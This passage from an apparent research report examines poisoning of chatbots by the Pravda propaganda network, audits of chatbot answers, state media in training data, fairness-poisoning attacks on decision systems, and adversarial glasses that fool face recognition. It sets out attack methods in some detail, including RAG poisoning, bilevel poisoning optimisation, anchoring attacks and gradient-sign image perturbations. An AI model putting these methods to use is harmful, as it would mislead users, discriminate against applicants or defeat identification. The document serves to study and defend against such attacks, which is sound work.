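DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says on this basis that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence does not show this for the Pravda network itself. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the completion test could not cover them. Being in the archive also does not guarantee that a page ends up in a model. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but the model could not reproduce any that DFRLab tried. A single crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not settle whether that share is enough to change a model's political answers, because that backdoor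 made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

The two routes also need different fixes. A company can immediately block its chatbot from retrieving a domain, but NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that the outlets it copies still carry the same stories. DFRLab considers full retraining the only way to remove propaganda learned in training. This is probably too pessimistic, since Graf and colleagues removed most of a planted commercial bias by fine-tuning on clean data.

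### What the audits counted

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and classify the answers. For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. One question was why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available there, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban.

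Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test in April 2025 and published it in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, five that closely followed specific claims on Pravda sites, and three about broad falsehoods that the press had widely debunked. They entered each prompt four times into each of four chatbots, from both Manchester and Bern.

Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and counted the Russian sources they cited. The study, *Talking points*, was carried out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation.

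Later audits were often larger. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). For the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

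| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Repeating a false claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
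| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the outlet's claims | About 17% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | Failing to debunk a claim clearly | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The results differ partly because each team counted different things. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, whereas Google's Gemini had the highest rate of false answers, at 13.5 per cent. Chatbots can also give false answers that do not come from the Pravda network. NewsGuard's figures imply about 151 false answers out of 450, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those debunked it. Because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources,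 the links cannot show how many of the false answers originated with the network.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones and counting as failures answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The last complaint is only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that labels a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats it with only a caution counts as a failure. Whether that is too strict depends on how much of an answer people read. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, and its answer expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

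### Leading questions and chosen topics

A question that assumes a falsehood makes the model more likely to build on it, and can also affect which pages its search finds. For example, someone who asks why Zelensky banned an app will tend to get pages that say he did.

ISD's audit shows the size of this effect. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones, and 24 per cent when the user demanded evidence for a fixed pro-Russian view. With equal numbers of each type, the overall rate is the plain average:

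(11 + 18 + 24) / 3 ≈ 18 per cent

If 90 per cent of real questions were neutral, 8 per cent biased and 2 per cent malicious, the same chatbots would score

0.90 × 11 + 0.08 × 18 + 0.02 × 24 ≈ 12 per cent

The second mix is invented because outsiders do not know what people really ask chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregate figures on these questions so that researchers can weight their results properly.

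The rate also varies with the topic of the question. In ISD's audit, chatbots cited a Russian state-attributed source in response to nearly a quarter of the questions about Ukrainian military recruitment, and they gave twice as many such citations for questions about peace talks as for questions about refugees. An auditor who starts from a list of known falsehoods will get a higher rate than one who starts from the news. Greene and Shapiro confirmed this within a single study, in which chatbots agreed with Kremlin narratives less often when the question came from ordinary reporting.

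Audit results also go out of date quickly. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on the war in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Between the two tests, the share of accurate English answers from the search chatbot Perplexity rose from 61 to 96 per cent. In NewsGuard's regular tests, however, which cover false news claims in general, the failure rate rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate rose because chatbots had begun to search the web and declined fewer questions. By January 2026 it had fallen to just over 28 per cent (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

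Publishing an audit can also change the results of the next one. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary. Companies may have made similar fixes in the few weeks between NewsGuard's report and Alyukov and colleagues' test, which could explain part of the gap between 34 and 5 per cent.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable text. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea to describe a problem with search engines, and it also applies to chatbots that rely on search engines. A Pravda article about an event may come first in the results if no newspaper has covered the event, but it will rank far down the list if a thousand newspapers have.

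Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids, not grooming, explain their results. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the team's own very specific ones. None of the 96 answers to the three broad prompts cited Pravda. They argue that successful grooming should have led chatbots to cite Pravda on all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against the idea that chatbots have absorbed a general pro-Kremlin slant, although it rests on only 13 prompts. It is less convincing against the poisoning of retrieved sources, because a planted page is most effective when no other page covers the same subject. The team accepts that a campaign could target voids but doubts that this one does, since the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. However, a network that publishes 10,000 articles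 a day hardly needs to target voids, because some of its articles will be the only ones on their subject.

In a data void, a handful of pages can also be enough to influence a chatbot's answers, as the two fake studies of bixonimania showed. In ISD's audit, a single RT article, reposted on an obscure Azerbaijani site, turned up in ChatGPT's answers to Italian, Spanish and German requests for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. It appeared beside verified sources, which made it look reliable. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for deliberately placing false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots will use it. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text. The tactic does not always succeed. Кратюк's Ukrainian summary of *Bloomberg* reporting describes fake Wikipedia-style sites that Russian organisations built to influence Google and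 chatbots, and adds that the plan failed in Armenia.

The obvious remedy is to fill the void with reliable information. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search results when a query falls into a void.

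### State media in training data

The best evidence that state-controlled text changes what models learn concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived largely from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with two sets of state texts. These were 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

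Commercial models have probably trained on such text too. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as for common phrases from the wider Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons on questions asked in Chinese about China. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripts' effect was not due only to their language or subject.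 However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the new articles came late in its training. The same number of articles would probably have less effect on a model already trained on billions of words of Chinese.

The team could not retrain commercial models, so they compared a model's answers in two languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and asked nine assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI model judged the answers instead, it chose the answer to the Chinese question 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for the larger GPT-4o, so the effect was not weaker in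 the larger model. The difference persisted when the team used questions from real users.

Finally, they tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is a correlation, and the cause may instead be that people who write in a country's language think better of its government. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

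Most of this is not strictly data poisoning. Chinese newspapers print government scripts to influence Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on foreign models has so far been unintended. They worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately. A person who asks about a government in its country's language may already get a more positive answer than someone who asks in English, and the answer comes with no source that would reveal why.

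### Voters and the freedom to receive information

A chatbot that presented a hostile state's fabricated story as news could damage free elections and the freedom to receive information under Article 10. Elections also create data voids. If a false story about a candidate appears two days before the vote, journalists may need most of that time to check it. Until they publish, the pages planted to spread it may be all a chatbot can find.

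No one knows whether this has changed any votes. The audits counted answers but did not measure how many people read or believed them, and a 10 per cent failure rate does no harm if nobody asks the question. Waight and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which language models persuaded people, but those results may not apply to someone who reads one doubtful answer about a Ukrainian power station.

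Chatbots may even improve on what people used before. In NPR's test, they left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Ordinary errors may matter more to voters than propaganda. Greene and Shapiro worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test models on questions about who could vote in the 2026 US elections, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

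The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude in this area. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three former members of parliament complained that the British government had not properly investigated Russian interference in elections. The Court accepted that a state should not remain passive when it has evidence of a threat to its democratic processes, but it left the choice of response largely to the government and found no violation.

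### The cost of filtering

Developers who filter propaganda out of training data can also remove legitimate speech. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the team first excluded websites on blocklists of propaganda outlets, but still found anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort that text into 200 clusters of documents with similar vocabulary, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

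Blocklists miss state media text that other people have copied elsewhere. In Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, only 12 per cent of the documents that matched state media came from a known government or news site. That is a reason to go beyond blocklists, but a filter based on subject cannot separate a Kremlin article about the war from an exiled Russian journalist's report on it, or hostile propaganda about gay people from what gay Russians write about their own lives. The model may then learn less about the subjects on which Russian speakers most need independent information.

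*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as content restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. Tilde's choice of clusters was not censorship by that definition, because the developers made it themselves. The blocklists are closer, because they target sites that authorities such as Latvia's media regulator have banned. Under Article 10, such bans must pass the same tests of legality and necessity as limits on private life. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the EU's General Court upheld a wartime ban on one of RT's channels, giving weight to the ban's temporary nature. It is less clear what the sanctions require of chatbots. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to clarify this, and recommends that companies either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly and explain who owns them.

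Labels restrict less than blocking does. They also help someone who has heard a rumour and wants to know where it came from, since a chatbot can hardly explain that if it may not cite the source. Alyukov and colleagues' results suggest that companies were far from labelling such sources reliably in 2025. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

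## Poisoned records that make a decision system discriminate

Many systems that help make decisions about people, such as borrowers or defendants, produce only a score, which is harder to question than a poisoned chatbot's text. These systems learn from tables with one row per person. Someone who can add rows to such a table may be able to make the model discriminate. Because most offices check only overall accuracy, the attacker tries to keep it steady while widening the gap in how the model treats two groups.

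### Measuring the gap

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, used two common measures of unfairness. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the approval rates of groups A and B. The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among people who are in fact eligible. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves someone and Y = 1 means that the person is eligible,

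demographic parity difference = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B) |

equal opportunity difference = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = 1) |

Both range from 0 (no gap) to 1. Some studies use a stricter measure, equalized odds. It also compares how often the model wrongly approves ineligible people in each group, and its value is the larger of the two gaps.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for housing benefit, and 600 in each group are eligible. The figures are invented.

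| | A, before | B, before | A, after poisoning | B, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people approved (of 600) | 540 | 540 | 590 | 510 |
| Ineligible people approved (of 400) | 40 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| All approvals (of 1,000) | 580 | 580 | 680 | 520 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the attack, both differences are zero. Afterwards, the demographic parity difference is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, and the equal opportunity difference is 590/600 − 510/600 ≈ 0.13. Accuracy is still 90 per cent in each group, so an office that compared accuracy between groups would also miss the attack. But most errors in group A are now undeserved approvals, and most in group B are wrongful refusals.

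An office can calculate demographic parity from its decisions and each person's group membership. To calculate equal opportunity, it must also know who was truly eligible. If it takes that information from its old files, it may be relying on labels the attacker falsified.

### One optimisation inside another

The attacker cannot set the model's parameters, only choose records and let the office train on them. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore wrote the attack as two linked problems. In simplified form:

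choose P to maximise U(θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P), and P contains at most ε · |D| records

D is the clean data, P is the poison and ε is the size of the poison relative to the clean data. The inner problem is the office's ordinary training, which minimises the loss L on every record in the table. The outer problem is the attacker's search for poison records that make the resulting model as unfair as possible. U measures that unfairness on separate, untouched records.

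Trying every possible set of records would mean training a new model for each. Solans and colleagues instead calculated how a small change in one poisoned record would shift the trained parameters, and how that shift would change the unfairness:

effect of the record on U = (effect of the record on θ\*) × (effect of θ\* on U)

They repeatedly adjusted the record in the direction that raised U, until U stopped rising. Each value had to stay within the range of the real data, so that an impossible value, such as an age of 300, would not expose the record. An attacker without access to the model can do the same calculation on a substitute model and hope that the resulting record also works against the real one.

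### What the experiments found

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica published to examine a US tool for predicting reoffending. They used records of 6,167 people from Broward County, Florida, each labelled by whether the person was rearrested within two years. Unfairness grew as they added poisoned records, which affected accuracy less. The black-box version of the attack became erratic once the poisoned records passed about 20 per cent, and accuracy sometimes fell so far that an operator would easily notice. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness. Poisoned records optimised against logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, also worked well on some other models but less well on decision trees.

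Mehrabi and colleagues added a cruder method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a real person's record and adds copies or near-copies of it, in the same group but with the opposite outcome. The attacker marks copies of refused members of A as approved and copies of approved members of B as refused, which pulls the model's dividing line in opposite directions for the two groups. Their other method, an optimisation like the one above, widened the gaps most. They tested both methods on a German credit dataset, a survey of drug use and COMPAS, with gender as the group.

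Two teams tried to reproduce this work, and both published under the title *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the paper alone. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the paper's five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues found that both attacks harmed fairness.

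Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked models trained under a fairness constraint, a rule that limits the gap between groups on the training data. In the run that came closest to keeping accuracy steady, they added about 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, a dataset of court records. Accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.3 per cent, or about two people in a test set of 528, while the demographic parity difference between black and white defendants rose from 0.175 to 0.246. However, the clean and test records came from the 60 per cent of the dataset that was easiest for a model to classify, so the result may not hold for a full set of court records.

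*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) presents the most recent of these attacks on tables of records, the proportional fairness attack. It adds records in which members of group A always get the favourable outcome and members of group B always get the unfavourable one. The attack uses a substitute model to find real people who still break this pattern, then copies their records with the outcome changed. It also works out which group to add to next. Chan and Tong proved that enough of these added records will make naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, decide by group alone. As the records accumulate, the other facts about a person cancel out and the link between group and outcome grows without limit.

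The table compares Van and colleagues' result (top row) with results from Chan and Tong, who also reran the anchoring attack.

| Attack | Data and model | Poisoned records per 100 clean | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered features | COMPAS, fairness-constrained | 10 | −0.4 | +0.071 |
| Anchoring | COMPAS, logistic regression | 100 | −0.3 | +0.155 |
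| Proportional | COMPAS, nearest neighbours | 100 | −4.4 | +0.114 |
| Proportional | COMPAS, logistic regression | 100 | −28.1 | +0.768 |
| Proportional | German credit, logistic regression | 100 | −23.5 | +0.782 |

Chan and Tong's attack used one poisoned record for every clean one, and accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points across the twelve combinations of dataset and model. These figures do not support their description of the attack as preserving overall performance. The older anchoring attack was far better hidden on COMPAS with logistic regression, but it made a decision tree trained on the same data slightly fairer.

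An extreme attack is hard to hide when two groups have similar true outcomes, because a model that treats them as opposites will be inaccurate. In Chan and Tong's version of COMPAS, 65 per cent of the advantaged gender and 53 per cent of the other had the favourable outcome. A model that decided by gender alone would reach the maximum unfairness of 1 on both measures, but it would be right only about 51 per cent of the time. The realistic danger is therefore a moderate gap, like the one in the invented example.

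The experiments may also make the attack look easier than it is, because the models in Chan and Tong's study received each person's gender as an input. A European benefits office that fed ethnicity into its model would have a legal problem even without an attack. If a model doesn't receive such traits, the poisoned records have to work through substitutes such as district or surname, which probably weakens the attack.

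### Who could plant the records

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that attackers might want to profit from skewed loan decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its system look unfair. Prejudice is another obvious motive. Getting access to enough of the training data is harder than having a motive. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on poisoning assumes attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of the training data.

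In a benefits office with 40,000 files, ten poisoned records for every hundred clean ones would mean 4,000 forgeries. Smaller numbers may have little effect. When Van and colleagues added only 2.5 poisoned records per hundred, the equalized odds gap stayed between 0.086 and 0.089, compared with 0.086 without an attack, although those attacks mainly targeted accuracy. But measuring the poison as a share of all records can understate the threat to a small group. The temporary worker's 400 false refusals equal 1 per cent of the office's files, but if the targeted district has only 2,000 files, they equal 20 per cent of that district's records.

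Applicants have limited means of poisoning the records. If the office retrains on new cases, applicants control the facts on the form but not the label, which comes from a caseworker's decision. A data supplier or an insider may control both. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) consider it more realistic for someone inside the process to choose which records to include, or influence their labels, than for an outsider to forge loan applications. In one of their attacks, the attacker only chose which records to add. Every added record was genuine and kept its true label, so an auditor who checked each against the original file would find nothing wrong.

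Grosse and colleagues refer to reported cases of poisoning in industry, but the fairness attacks described here are all experiments on public datasets. A lack of known incidents would be weak evidence that none have happened, because a successful fairness attack looks like ordinary historical bias and few offices would investigate it as a crime.

### Defences

A common way to clean training data is to remove outliers. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe a filter that calculates the average record for each outcome and deletes records too far from it. Mehrabi and colleagues built their attacks to pass such filters by moving each poisoned record back inside the permitted region. Chang and colleagues' attack uses genuine records, so a filter would have no forged records to find.

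The filter may also delete the records of people it should protect. Suppose 900 approved applicants from the majority earn about €30,000 and 100 from a minority earn about €15,000. The average is €28,500, which is about €13,500 from a typical minority income and €1,500 from a typical majority income. If incomes vary little within each group, a filter that removes the 5 per cent of records furthest from the average will delete 50 minority records, half the minority's total, and none from the majority. An office could find out how often this happens with real records by counting deletions by group before it trains its system.

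Chan and Tong recommend monitoring fairness measures, since their attack can otherwise go unnoticed. In the invented example, chance would produce an approval gap above 0.04 only about one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.16 would stand out. With 50 applicants in group B, that one-in-twenty threshold rises to about 0.14, and the same gap would barely stand out from chance. The office also needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts recording that information.

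Monitoring also requires test records that the attacker could not tamper with. Chang and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS under a constraint that held the equalized odds gap to 0.01 on the training data. On clean test data the gap was 0.06. When they added ten well-chosen records for every hundred, the gap on clean data rose to 0.37, even though the model still had to satisfy its constraint in training. An attack of the same size on a model with no fairness constraint raised the gap only from 0.21 to 0.26.

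The constraint backfired because it makes a small group count for as much as a large one. This gives each record in the small group more influence, and most of the poisoned records were added to the smallest combination of race and outcome. Van and colleagues also found that tighter constraints on equalized odds could make a model more vulnerable to attack, while tighter limits on demographic parity usually reduced the gap under attack but made the model less accurate. A fairness constraint still helps against ordinary bias, but an office should not treat it as a security measure.

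Banks that may not share customer records can train a model jointly. Each bank trains on its own data and sends its parameter changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious bank then needs no forged records, because it can send biased changes. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, proposed giving less weight to banks whose models are unfair:

weight of bank k = (η − Fₖ) / Σ (η − Fⱼ)

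Fₖ is the equal opportunity difference of bank k's model on its own customers, and η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01, two honest banks each have a difference of 0.1, and an attacker has a difference of 0.6. The attacker's weight is then 0.41 / 2.23, or 18 per cent, instead of a third. But if the honest banks' differences are already 0.7, the attacker's model is fairer than theirs by this measure and gets a weight of 40 per cent.

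In tests on Taiwanese credit card data, an attacker who lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy got 41 per cent less weight than under equal weighting. On US census data, where the honest participants' models were already unfair, milder attackers got slightly more than an equal share. Even on the Taiwanese data, reducing the attacker's weight did not by itself make the honest banks' models fairer to customers. The method also assumes that every bank reports its own score truthfully, which an attacker is unlikely to do.

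### Discrimination without a discriminating official

A refused applicant from group B can claim indirect discrimination without proving that anyone attacked the system or that a caseworker was prejudiced. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the authorities had sent a disproportionate number of Roma children to special schools. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination without proof of intent, and that the state must then justify the difference. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) shifts the burden of proof in a similar way.

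The applicant has only one letter, so she must first get the statistics. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An applicant in the invented example would need the results of about 2,000 decisions, sorted by ethnicity, and the office may never have compiled them.

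If she obtains the figures, she still has to show that the gap is large enough to matter. Solans and colleagues describe a US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. Here the ratio is 0.52 / 0.68, or 76 per cent, so the system fails the test. But an attacker who knows the rule can keep the ratio at 81 per cent, so that the poisoned system passes.

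The office will probably reply that its model is 90 per cent accurate for both groups, which is true. She can answer that its mistakes harm group B far more, but only if she knows how many eligible people it refused. Proving that the attack caused her refusal is harder still. The clean model refused 60 eligible people in group B, and the poisoned one refuses 90. If those 60 are among the 90, there is a one in three chance that the attack caused her refusal.

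Evidence of poisoning would help her, because an office can hardly justify a rule that its model learned from forged records. The office therefore has little incentive to look for such evidence. If it finds the forgeries, retraining the model will correct only future decisions. An effective remedy under Article 13 would probably require the office to reassess all 480 people it refused in group B, using a model trained on clean records. To do that, it must know which of its records are clean.

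## Face recognition fooled by altered appearance

Clean training records do not protect a model against evasion, because the attacker alters only the input. Researchers have fooled face recognition systems with printed glasses, a patch on the forehead and a phone held near the mouth. Police use such systems to look for suspects, so a false match can lead to an arrest, and a missed match can let a dangerous person walk past a camera unrecognized.

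### How small changes add up

Suppose a simple model checks whether a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels shows a certain person. Each pixel has a brightness xᵢ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each brightness by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The weights are partly positive and partly negative, with an average absolute value of 0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, which few people would notice. If the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, all 10,000 changes push the score in the same direction:

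change in score = ε · Σ |wᵢ| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of exactly 0.01, random changes typically move the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against a planned change, which moves the score a hundred times as far. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), moving the score from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability of a match from 38 to 62 per cent.

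Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f_θ(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and x̃ the adversarial example. The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images the team altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes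 that a larger ε makes the attack more likely to succeed but the change easier to see.

The repeated form takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f_θ(xₜ), y)) )

The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x. Here t counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and clip moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces y with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) traces the repeated form to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016 and to Madry and colleagues, who developed it as projected gradient descent in 2017.

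The attack methods work, but the linear explanation behind them is in doubt. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict its main assumption, showing that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. That may be one reason why recalculating the gradient during the attack helps.

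### Why attacks transfer

Calculating a model's gradient requires white-box access, but an attacker without that access can use the gradient of a substitute model, because an image that fools one model often fools another.

The linear example shows why this takes only a modest resemblance. Suppose a second model also has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and their signs agree with the first model's on 60 per cent of pixels. A change designed for the first model then pushes the second model's score the right way on 6,000 pixels and the wrong way on 4,000:

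0.01 × 0.01 × (6,000 − 4,000) = 0.2

This is a fifth of the effect on the first model, but 20 times the effect of random noise. Models trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to learn similar features, so an attack on one is likely to have some effect on another. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, found that knowing a system's architecture helps a black-box attacker far more than knowing its training data.

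Most current face recognition models turn a face into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two faces point in the same direction, and the system declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, found that different models arrange faces in similar ways. They blended a fixed set of reference faces in the same proportions using two models, and a third model almost always accepted the two resulting faces as the same person.

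### Printed glasses

An attacker in front of a camera controls only their own appearance, and has to cope with lighting, distance and movement. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that printed eyeglass frames can be enough to fool face recognition. The researchers had white-box access to the networks they attacked. For the tests with real glasses, they trained one network to recognise ten people and another to recognise 143, including three of the researchers in each group.

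They began with digital images. When the attack could alter any pixel of the face, it succeeded every time, with an average change of just 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a pattern would not survive in the physical world, because printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average. The team therefore confined the attack to the frames, about 6.5 per cent of the image, where the colours could change as much as necessary. To make the wearer pass for a target t, they looked for a pattern r that minimised

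Σ loss(f_θ(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern works for more than one pose. During the search for the pattern, the computer also shifted and tilted the frames slightly, as happens when people wear glasses. TV, the total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and a low value helps because cameras do not capture abrupt changes well. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. A wearer who only wants to avoid recognition needs a pattern that raises the loss for their own identity.

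Each pair of frames cost about 22 US cents to print. The three researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and moved their heads slightly during each session of 30 to 50 pictures. They used different frames for avoiding recognition and for impersonating someone else.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Avoided recognition | Target | Taken for the target | Taken for the target with high confidence |
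|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | 97.2% | A male colleague | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

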